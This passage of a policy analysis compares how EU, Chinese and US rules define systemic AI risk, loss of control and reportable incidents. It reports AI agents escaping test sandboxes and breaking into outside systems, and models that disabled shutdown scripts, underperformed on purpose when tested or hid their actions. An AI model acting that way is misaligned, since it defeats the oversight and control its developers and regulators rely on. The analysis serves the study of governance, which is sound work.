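The last condition is that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build products on it to their customers. For example, if a popular coding model kept writing login pages with the same weakness, thousands of firms could copy it into their products before anyone noticed.

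### Which models the rules cover

Testing every model's capabilities would be slow, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold. A model with half as many weights would need 6 × 10^24, which is below it. But Article 51 counts cumulative compute, so if its developer later trained the smaller model for another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total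 of 1.1 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold.

According to EY (2025), a provider can challenge the presumption when it notifies the Commission by arguing that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the argument is convincing.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This matters because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A small model trained mainly on virology papers might be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger one trained on novels.

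Recital 111 calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. As a result, the threshold captures a growing number of ordinary models, even though the definition covers only those with the most advanced capabilities.

### From a risk to a release decision

CSET (2025) summarises the four duties that Article 55 places on providers of models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. The practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, whose third chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it agree to work through these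 steps before they release a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for them. In one scenario, a biology student might use the model to grow a dangerous virus.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the results with risk tiers set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities. One tier might begin where students who use the model can complete a laboratory step that others usually fail.
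4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model.
5. If they are not, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and start again.

The provider makes the decision in step 4. It must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

Fixing risk tiers in advance makes it harder for a provider to adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release. CSET argues that it prevents this, but a provider can still revise its tiers if it records the change and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET also describes the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", the benefit that harmonised standards give to manufacturers. Samwald and colleagues write more cautiously that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of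 compliance.

### The four compulsory risks and the open list

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example by finding software weaknesses automatically.
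- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must consider examples such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals ("non-human welfare"). A risk from this open list counts as systemic only if the provider concludes that it meets the conditions in Article 3(65).

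The drafters and their critics disagreed about which risks providers should have to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a main systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a separate list of risks that providers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection from those risks voluntary.

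The definition partly supports the drafters. Discrimination is hardly "specific" to the most advanced models, since the supermarket's hiring software can discriminate with far simpler technology. But the critics could reply that Article 3(65) itself names fundamental rights, and that thousands of employers might use the same general-purpose model to rank applicants. A bias in that model would spread across the value chain much as the faulty login page does.

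The final text is a compromise that treats risks to fundamental rights less strictly than risks from weapons. Providers must consider risks to rights, but can conclude that a particular model poses no systemic risk of this kind. The European Commission's public summary, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), nevertheless lists "threats to fundamental rights" directly after the four compulsory risks, as though all five had the same status.

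### Safety mitigations and security mitigations

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't define "safety" or "security" in its glossary. But it divides technical protections between two commitments, one for safety and one for security. This is the clearest official separation of the two words in the American, Chinese and European documents.

| | Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) | Security mitigations (Commitment 6) |
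|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit harm from the model's behaviour and use | Prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| Examples | Filtering training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring output, limiting access to vetted users | Encrypting the weights, multi-factor login, background checks on staff |
| Typical opponent | A user with a jailbreak | A thief, a spy or a disloyal employee |
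| End point | None before the end of the model's life | Publication or secure deletion of the weights |

The division between safety and security depends on what a measure protects, not on whether anyone intends harm. Training a model to refuse a fraudster who asks for a fake bank letter is a safety mitigation, although the fraudster acts deliberately. Resistance to jailbreaks also counts as safety, whereas Qi and colleagues treated a successful jailbreak as a security failure. Leaks of a model fall under security even when they are accidental.

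The line between safety and security is less clear when the threat comes from the model itself. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees, because a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer. They list sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, as a security mitigation against this. But a model that escapes its sandbox may attack someone else's computers without copying its weights. This is a security failure because the isolation didn't hold, and also a safety failure because of how the model behaved.

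### Whether the division could work elsewhere

Other governments could adopt this division without first agreeing on the meaning of "safety". A Chinese translator could call the two groups "measures for model behaviour" and "measures to protect the model", and avoid the ambiguity of *anquan*. US and Chinese bodies already cover much of the content. CAISI writes guidelines on the security of AI systems and tests whether models can help with cyber attacks and weapons, and TC260's Framework covers both kinds of measures.

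According to CSET, the Code might spread beyond Europe because training a model of this size is so expensive that a company is unlikely to build a separate European version. Protections built into the model could then benefit users everywhere. However, companies can comply with the Act by means other than the Code, which would limit the Code's influence.

A shared division between safety and security would also not resolve the main political disagreement, because each government would still choose which harms to prevent. Filtering a model's output is a safety mitigation whether the filter removes instructions for nerve gas or criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. Other governments would find the concept of systemic risk harder to adopt, because its definition depends on effects on the Union market.

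### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic. It also mentioned xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

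The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many models with systemic risk the Code covers, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only a few providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies without such models may sign it voluntarily. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show that it does so by other means.

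### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set dealt with safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The news site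 Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

By then the Commission had a concrete case to worry about, because in July OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

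On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

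Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt it, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. That argument fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules but is harder to reconcile with the exemption. The Commission has a stronger case with companies that signed the Code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they agreed to manage systemic risks during development as well as after release.

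On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there were, which ones affected Europe and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

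Uuk also describes an open letter in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to move from asking questions to conducting evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the AI Office to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The office has the legal power to overrule a provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable, but without such checks it has little independent evidence on which to do so. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a breach or a fine.

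## Loss of control and misalignment in official risk definitions

When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, the EU's Code of Practice and both versions then published of TC260's Framework already used the term "loss of control" for this danger. In the US, Biden's executive order had used similar wording, but it was no longer in force.

Officials can include loss of control in a risk definition, a cause of it such as misalignment, both, or neither. Their choice affects what a company has to look for. A company that must prevent loss of control might need only a reliable off switch. If it must prevent misalignment, it also has to find out what its model has learned to pursue, which is much harder.

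### The EU's recital and definition

Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, states that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is close to the contrast engineers draw between deliberate and accidental harm. The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a risk.

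The legislators name two possible causes, misalignment and self-replication, but are vague about the outcome. "Issues of control" could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can stop. They credit the list to "international approaches" and so avoid saying how serious they think these risks are.

According to *Recitals*, an online guide to the Act, the 180 recitals impose no obligations of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret ambiguous articles. Article 3(65) is likely to need such interpretation because it defines systemic risk without listing the risks. If a provider argued that loss of control was too speculative to count as a systemic risk, the Commission could cite recital 110.

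The Code defines loss of control as risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "reliably", a model that ignores one shutdown command in a hundred may qualify, even if it has done no harm.

Read literally, the definition also covers the loss of only one of the three abilities. Publishing a model's weights would then count as loss of control, because nobody can shut down every copy afterward, even though each user can still switch off their own. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since they allow providers to publish weights.

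The same definition lists many possible causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Intent and values can conflict. For example, a model that writes a fake bank letter for a fraudster does what he intends but acts against values that most people share.

The Commission's publicity makes the legal position on loss of control sound firmer than it is. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a Commission press release that gives "risks related to loss of control over the model" as an example of systemic risk and adds that the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate such risks. The Act's binding articles require this for systemic risks in general. The voluntary Code names and defines loss of control, so a provider that hasn't signed it may argue for a different definition.

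### *Shikong* in the three versions of China's Framework

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), which people also use for a skidding car or a spreading fire. It describes the thing that is out of control but does not specify who has lost control of it. Chinese officials have to specify that separately, and they have not always given the same answer.

Version 1.0 of the Framework treated loss of control as a future risk. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 could not rule out that AI would one day obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside changed attitudes to work and having children. Self-awareness is an odd part of the loss-of-control scenario, because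 there is no agreed test for it and a program can copy itself without it.

In version 2.0, TC260 changed the scenario so that loss of control begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. Such a leap might not give officials the time to react that a gradual rise in ability would. Version 2.0 also added the governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, described by The Straits Times, the principle is meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. In both versions, the risk is that humanity loses control.

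By version 3.0, TC260 was citing industry reports of existing models that were ordered to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Other models noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, to get a better assessment. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and the tests harder to trust.

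These examples appear among the inherent risks, under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations". But TC260 also uses *shikong* and similar expressions elsewhere. Under application risks, it says that one robot going out of control can disrupt a whole group. In the introduction to the derivative risks, it says AI might escape human control altogether. In the preface, it warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what people can foresee and control. This last concern is different because it could arise even if every individual system obeyed its operator.

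TC260 keeps the principle from version 2.0 but now describes out-of-control agent behaviour as a "prominent" risk. It wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It also calls for research into agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, but doesn't define "catastrophic".

Version 3.0 also covers misalignment. TC260 warns that a model will not absorb the safety rules if "safety alignment" during training is inadequate. In a separate entry, it warns that false or biased training data can affect a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal content. Since Chinese law prohibits some political content, a model could answer a political question accurately and still count as badly aligned. EU legislators wrote of alignment with "human intent", a standard the same answer would probably meet.

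### Other Chinese officials on loss of control

Wang Lihong's list of five AI risks, which she presented for the CAC two weeks before the release of version 3.0, has the strongest wording. The Chinese text, reproduced on the Party newspaper website 光明网 in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), has "extreme loss-of-control risk" (*jiduan shikong fengxian*) in the heading of the second item and calls for a high degree of vigilance. The English report in Global Times is milder, leaving out "extreme" and summarising the item as "model-control risks".

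Wang's heading is more dramatic than her evidence, which consists of recent tests in which agents bypassed sandboxes and attacked real systems outside them. These are failures of a company's control over its own model. She may mean that the incidents point to something worse, but the only cause she names is the models' rapidly growing capabilities.

In a May 2026 policy, three Chinese government bodies, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, used a more modest term, naming "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's version of the Reuters report. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it. Users should be told about the decisions agents make on their own, and keep the final say. These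 measures concern operational failures rather than human extinction. For example, if an office assistant starts deleting the wrong files, the developer should be able to stop it and restore them.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents. If it takes effect with similar requirements, Chinese companies will have binding duties on loss of control in this everyday sense, which the Framework alone doesn't impose.

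The Foreign Ministry's statements are harder to interpret. Guo Jiakun spoke of AI "getting out of control" and said in the same answer that China would ensure AI was "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Sheehan linked the second expression, a Party phrase, to China's own control of the technology, but journalists who had asked about AI that might kill people would naturally have taken both expressions to refer to that danger.

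Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did not include loss of control among his six risks. He expects cyber conflict to reach a stage of "AI against AI", but the dangers he describes in HK01's long extracts come from hostile forces, foreign companies and careless users. His remedies begin with the Party's overall leadership. Chen's list suggests that the ministry worries far more about people using AI against the state than about an AI system attacking China on its own, though it would presumably care about that too.

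### Washington's revoked clause and its successors

Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the clearest federal wording on loss of control, in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. One of its three examples was a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

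The clause describes evasion of control through deception, but it is unclear who does the evading. The obvious reading is that the model deceives its operators. The words would also fit a model that helps a dishonest trader hide transactions from a supervisor, in which case the trader is still in control of the model.

The clause also had less practical effect than its place in the order suggests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers could therefore tell whether they had to report without testing a model for deception.

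Later federal documents treat control as a practical concern for people using AI. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Its stated reason was that a model is hard to use for defence or other work where lives are at stake if nobody can predict what it will do. The plan contains no scenario in which people permanently lose control.

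Neither CAISI's six tasks nor the White House Accord mentions loss of control by name. The Accord's signatories made promises on "alignment" and unintended hacking, which concern a cause of loss of control and one of its harmful results, but they did not define alignment.

### California and New York

OhmyNews reports that Congress has discussed audits of developers, a kill switch and a ban on developing superintelligence, but that state laws such as California's are filling the gap in the absence of uniform federal rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

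The definition of that term sets a high bar. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
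- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item puts loss of control into binding California law and specifies whose control is meant. Companies' plans must also cover models that get around oversight during internal use, before any release. The law's separate definition of incidents that developers must report includes deception.

The wording still leaves some odd cases. If a terrorist jailbreaks a model and uses it to cause a disaster, the model has arguably evaded its developer's control, since it broke the rules the developer trained into it, even though a human directed it throughout. A model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing has certainly evaded control, but it counts as a catastrophic risk only if its developer can foresee harm on the required scale.

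New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model's own conduct. The model's conduct counted only if it occurred with "no meaningful human intervention" and was equivalent to a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

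This defines autonomy without mentioning misalignment or escape. If a fraudster told an agent to empty as many bank accounts as it could and left it to run unsupervised, the agent might meet the definition while doing exactly what he wanted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. The original wording never came into force, but it shows that legislators can regulate many of the same disasters without defining "control".

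### The wording compared

| Text | Legal force | Outcome named | Causes or signs named | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | Guides interpretation | Vaguely: "issues of control" | Misalignment, self-replication | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary | Yes, with a definition | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and others | "Humans" |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Non-binding | Yes | Self-replication, self-awareness, seeking power | Humanity's |
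| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Non-binding | Yes, also in a principle | A sudden leap in intelligence, self-replication | Humanity's |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Non-binding | Yes, also in a principle | Poor alignment, deception, resisting shutdown | Operators' and humanity's |
| CAC's list of risks (2026) | None (press conference) | Yes: "extreme" loss of control | Growing capabilities, sandbox escapes | Companies', judging by the examples |
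| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes: "evasion of human control" | Deception, obfuscation | "Human" |
| White House Accord (2026) | Voluntary | No | Alignment, unintended hacking | Companies', by implication |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding | Yes | Deception, in the definition of incidents | The developer's or user's |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Amended before it took effect | No | Autonomous conduct | Not stated |

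The broadest statements have the least legal force. TC260 discusses human survival in a document that companies are not required to follow, while California's law can lead to fines but covers only large disasters.

### Developer, state or humanity

The table could be taken to show that Washington, Brussels and Beijing worry about the same thing. Sheehan and Singer's reading of version 2.0 suggests the same, and Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them, according to The Standard.

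"Control" has at least three meanings in these documents. It can mean a developer's or operator's control of a particular system, a state's control over what AI may do on its territory, or humanity's control over AI. One kind can be lost while another remains. If a criminal gang steals a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer has lost control and the state may have too, but humanity hasn't, because the gang can still switch the model off. If a company uses an obedient model to overthrow a government, only the state has lost control.

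OhmyNews is only partly right that the United States sees AI risk as technology escaping from humans, while China sees it as technology escaping from the order of state and society. The description of China fits Chen's article and the entries on ideological security, but not TC260's passages on loss of control. Version 1.0 describes AI competing with humans, and version 3.0 describes models that disable a shutdown script, which are both closer to the risk OhmyNews attributes to the United States. The description of the United States is not quite right either, since the California legislators wrote about developers and users, and the Action Plan addresses whether the armed forces can rely on their tools.

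The state has a larger role in China's response to the risk than in its description of the risk. The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable, and rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards and security assessments. They have not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has. In practice, "human control" in China therefore means that operators can stop their systems and regulators can supervise the operators. Under the White House Accord, it means control by the companies themselves. The two governments could both agree to keep AI under human control and still implement quite different arrangements.

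Among the official documents, TC260's mentions risks to the survival of humanity, while the Action Plan, CAISI's tasks and the accord do not. This is nearly the reverse of the contrast in The Standard between a US debate about existential threats and a more practical Chinese attitude. The American debate that Reuters describes is mostly among researchers and company heads, and little of it has reached federal policy.

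Severity also causes confusion. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they varied widely. It proposed three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The office assistant deleting the wrong files would be a deviation. Most of the disasters in California's definition would be bounded loss of control, if people could eventually contain them. TC260's scenario of AI competing with humans for control would be strict loss of control if it could not be reversed.

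The documents agree most at the lower end of that scale. TC260, the EU's drafters and the signatories of the accord all want to stop a model that breaks out of a test and attacks someone else's computers, for much the same reasons. Engineers in all three places can check whether a system stops when its operator tells it to without first deciding which humans "human control" refers to. The evidence of a shared concern about strict loss of control is weaker, consisting mainly of Chinese guidance, a voluntary European code and one American clause that is no longer in force.

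## What counts as an AI incident, tested on four cases

Governments have to be more exact when they require companies to report incidents than when they list risks, because a company must work out within days, or in China within hours, whether it has to report an event. The US federal accord and guidance of 2026 are voluntary, so the main binding US text in force is California's law on frontier models.

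### Five definitions

| Text | Term | Events that count | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days |
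| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| China's reporting measures | Cybersecurity incident | Harm to networks, systems or data that affects the country, society or the economy | Usually the provincial CAC office | 1 to 4 hours |
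| OECD definition | AI incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | None |

DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the terms in Article 3(49) as vague. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious to count, but the definition has no such condition for an infringement of rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems on the EU market must report incidents. They have at most 15 days, ten after a death, and two for incidents involving critical infrastructure or widespread infringements.

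The Commission was due to publish guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025 but still had only a draft that September. The draft (European Commission, 2025) does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers report to the AI Office.

For those models, the Code of Practice sets the deadlines and adds a category that Article 3(49) lacks, the "serious cybersecurity breach". Signatories must report such breaches, which include cyber attacks and the theft of a model's weights, within five days. A breach probably counts as a "serious incident" even if it causes none of the harms in Article 3(49), because the drafters would otherwise have had little reason to list breaches separately. A signatory could still argue that it doesn't, since the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. Signatories don't have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a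 serious incident could have happened but did not.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an incident more narrowly. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

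China applies its general cybersecurity rules to AI companies. The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI has no detailed reporting duty, but the CAC's incident measures have applied to all network operators since November 2025. China Law Library's translation of the measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, lists human action, attacks, flaws in hardware or software, and force majeure as possible causes of an incident. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and most companies within four.

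The CAC sorts incidents into four grades, and lawyers disagree about whether companies must report the lowest. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* treats even these "general" incidents as reportable, while Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* excludes them. The translated measures support Zhong Lun, because they require reports only for the upper three grades. An incident at an ordinary company reaches the lowest of those three if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

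TC260 also published an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It separates content incidents, data incidents and cyber attacks, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories in all, which TC260 grades by the importance of the service and its data, business losses and harm to society. The guide is a technical document rather than a law, and the newsletter AI Safety in China notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks.

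Other Chinese officials have planned for more serious incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside natural disasters.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined "AI incident" in 2024 so that countries could compare data. Its list of harms resembles the one in Article 3(49) but sets no threshold of seriousness, and it adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), which compares the two definitions, warns that the EU's threshold will be hard to apply uniformly. The Commission wants its reporting system to fit with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

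### An agent that breaks out of a test

Suppose an agent under test breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, reads some data and injures nobody.

Article 73 does not apply, because an agent under test is not a high-risk system on the market. A developer that has signed the Code must still tell the AI Office within five days, because the reporting commitment also applies during development. The Code doesn't define a "serious" breach, so a developer might dispute that a brief intrusion qualifies. Whether a company that hasn't signed must report depends on whether the AI Act applies to models before release, which is disputed.

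In California the developer would probably have nothing to report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage is far below the billion dollars needed for a catastrophic risk. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, and an agent that escapes through a hole in its sandbox has not necessarily deceived anyone. If it also hid its actions from the developer's monitors, the developer would have to report the deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also exempts deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exception probably wouldn't apply, because a hacking test is meant to elicit hacking, not lies to the developer.

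Under the Chinese measures, the company that suffered the break-in would have to report it if the damage reached the CAC's thresholds, which reading a few files might not. It is unclear whether the developer must also report damage that its agent did to somebody else's network. There may be no duty to report at all if the victim is abroad, because the measures cover only incidents within China's borders, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The measures also require operators to report possible crimes to the police at once, but it is debatable whether a break-in that no person intended is a crime.

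Under the OECD's definition, the event is an AI incident if it harmed property or violated somebody's rights, and otherwise a hazard.

### A chatbot that gives a banned political answer

A user asks a public chatbot in China about politics, and the chatbot responds with a call to overthrow the socialist system. Article 4 of the Interim Measures on generative AI services bans such content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the competent authority. Article 14 sets no threshold of harm, so one answer seen by one person is enough to trigger these duties. It refers to "illegal content" rather than an "incident".

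It is less certain whether the answer is also a cybersecurity incident, since the chatbot's network is working normally. The CAC's December 2023 draft grading guide counted the spread of illegal information when someone had attacked and altered an important website or platform. A total of 100,000 shares or a million views was enough for the top grade. Under that wording, the answer would be easier to classify as an incident if a hacker had put it there than if the model had produced it unprompted. This is one of the few places where intent affects a Chinese duty, even though *anquan* covers both cases.

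Neither the EU nor California requires anyone to report the answer because of its political content, and the answer would usually be lawful speech in both places. A provider in the EU might have to report a chatbot if its political output led to one of the harms in Article 3(49), but the reason for reporting would be the harm. The OECD's definition also requires harm.

### A hiring model that discriminates

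If the supermarket's high-risk hiring system leads to unlawful discrimination against women, the system's provider must report a "serious incident" to the authority in the country where the discrimination happened. The authority must then inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

One source of doubt is when the reporting duty starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for hiring systems to December 2027. A provider could reasonably argue that it need not report incidents with a high-risk system until the rules that make the system high-risk apply.

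It is harder to decide when unequal results become an infringement. Article 73 requires a report once a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. That helps a provider who is unsure what the software did, but not one who knows what it did and is unsure whether it was unlawful, as with the forklift licences that more men than women hold. A cautious provider would report, while another might wait for a court to rule.

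Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires makers of some products, such as medical devices, to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because those products already have their own rules for reporting accidents. A maker would therefore report a patient's death under the device rules and discrimination under the AI Act.

The Californian law doesn't cover this case, because discrimination is not among the harms it lists and a hiring model would rarely be large enough to qualify. In China, the Interim Measures require providers to take steps against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and other characteristics. But they exclude companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover an employer's internal tool. The cybersecurity measures don't apply either, because a biased score doesn't damage a network. The OECD would count the case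 as an AI incident.

### Stolen model weights

An intruder copies the weights of a leading model, and so far nobody has used the copy. The Code of Practice explicitly sets a five-day deadline for reporting this. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by anyone without authorisation. The deadline is therefore the same whether an intruder took the weights or the model copied itself. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft does not meet the definition in Article 3(49), which requires an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system".

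In California, a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. The developer might never learn that someone in another country was hurt with its model. The law's whistleblower section has a wider definition that also includes property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees are protected. It doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

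The Chinese measures probably apply, because theft harms the developer's data. Training a leading model costs far more than the 5 million yuan threshold, but the developer still has its own copy, so it could dispute that the training cost is a "direct" loss. The theft might also qualify as a leak of what the law calls "important data" if it threatened national security. If either threshold is met, the developer must tell the provincial CAC office within four hours and must also report the suspected crime to the police.

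For the OECD, the theft is most naturally a hazard, since no AI system has caused harm yet.

### The results compared

| Case | Place | Reportable? | Recipient and term | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters outside systems | EU | Yes, for Code signatories | AI Office; "serious incident" | Whether non-signatories have the same duty |
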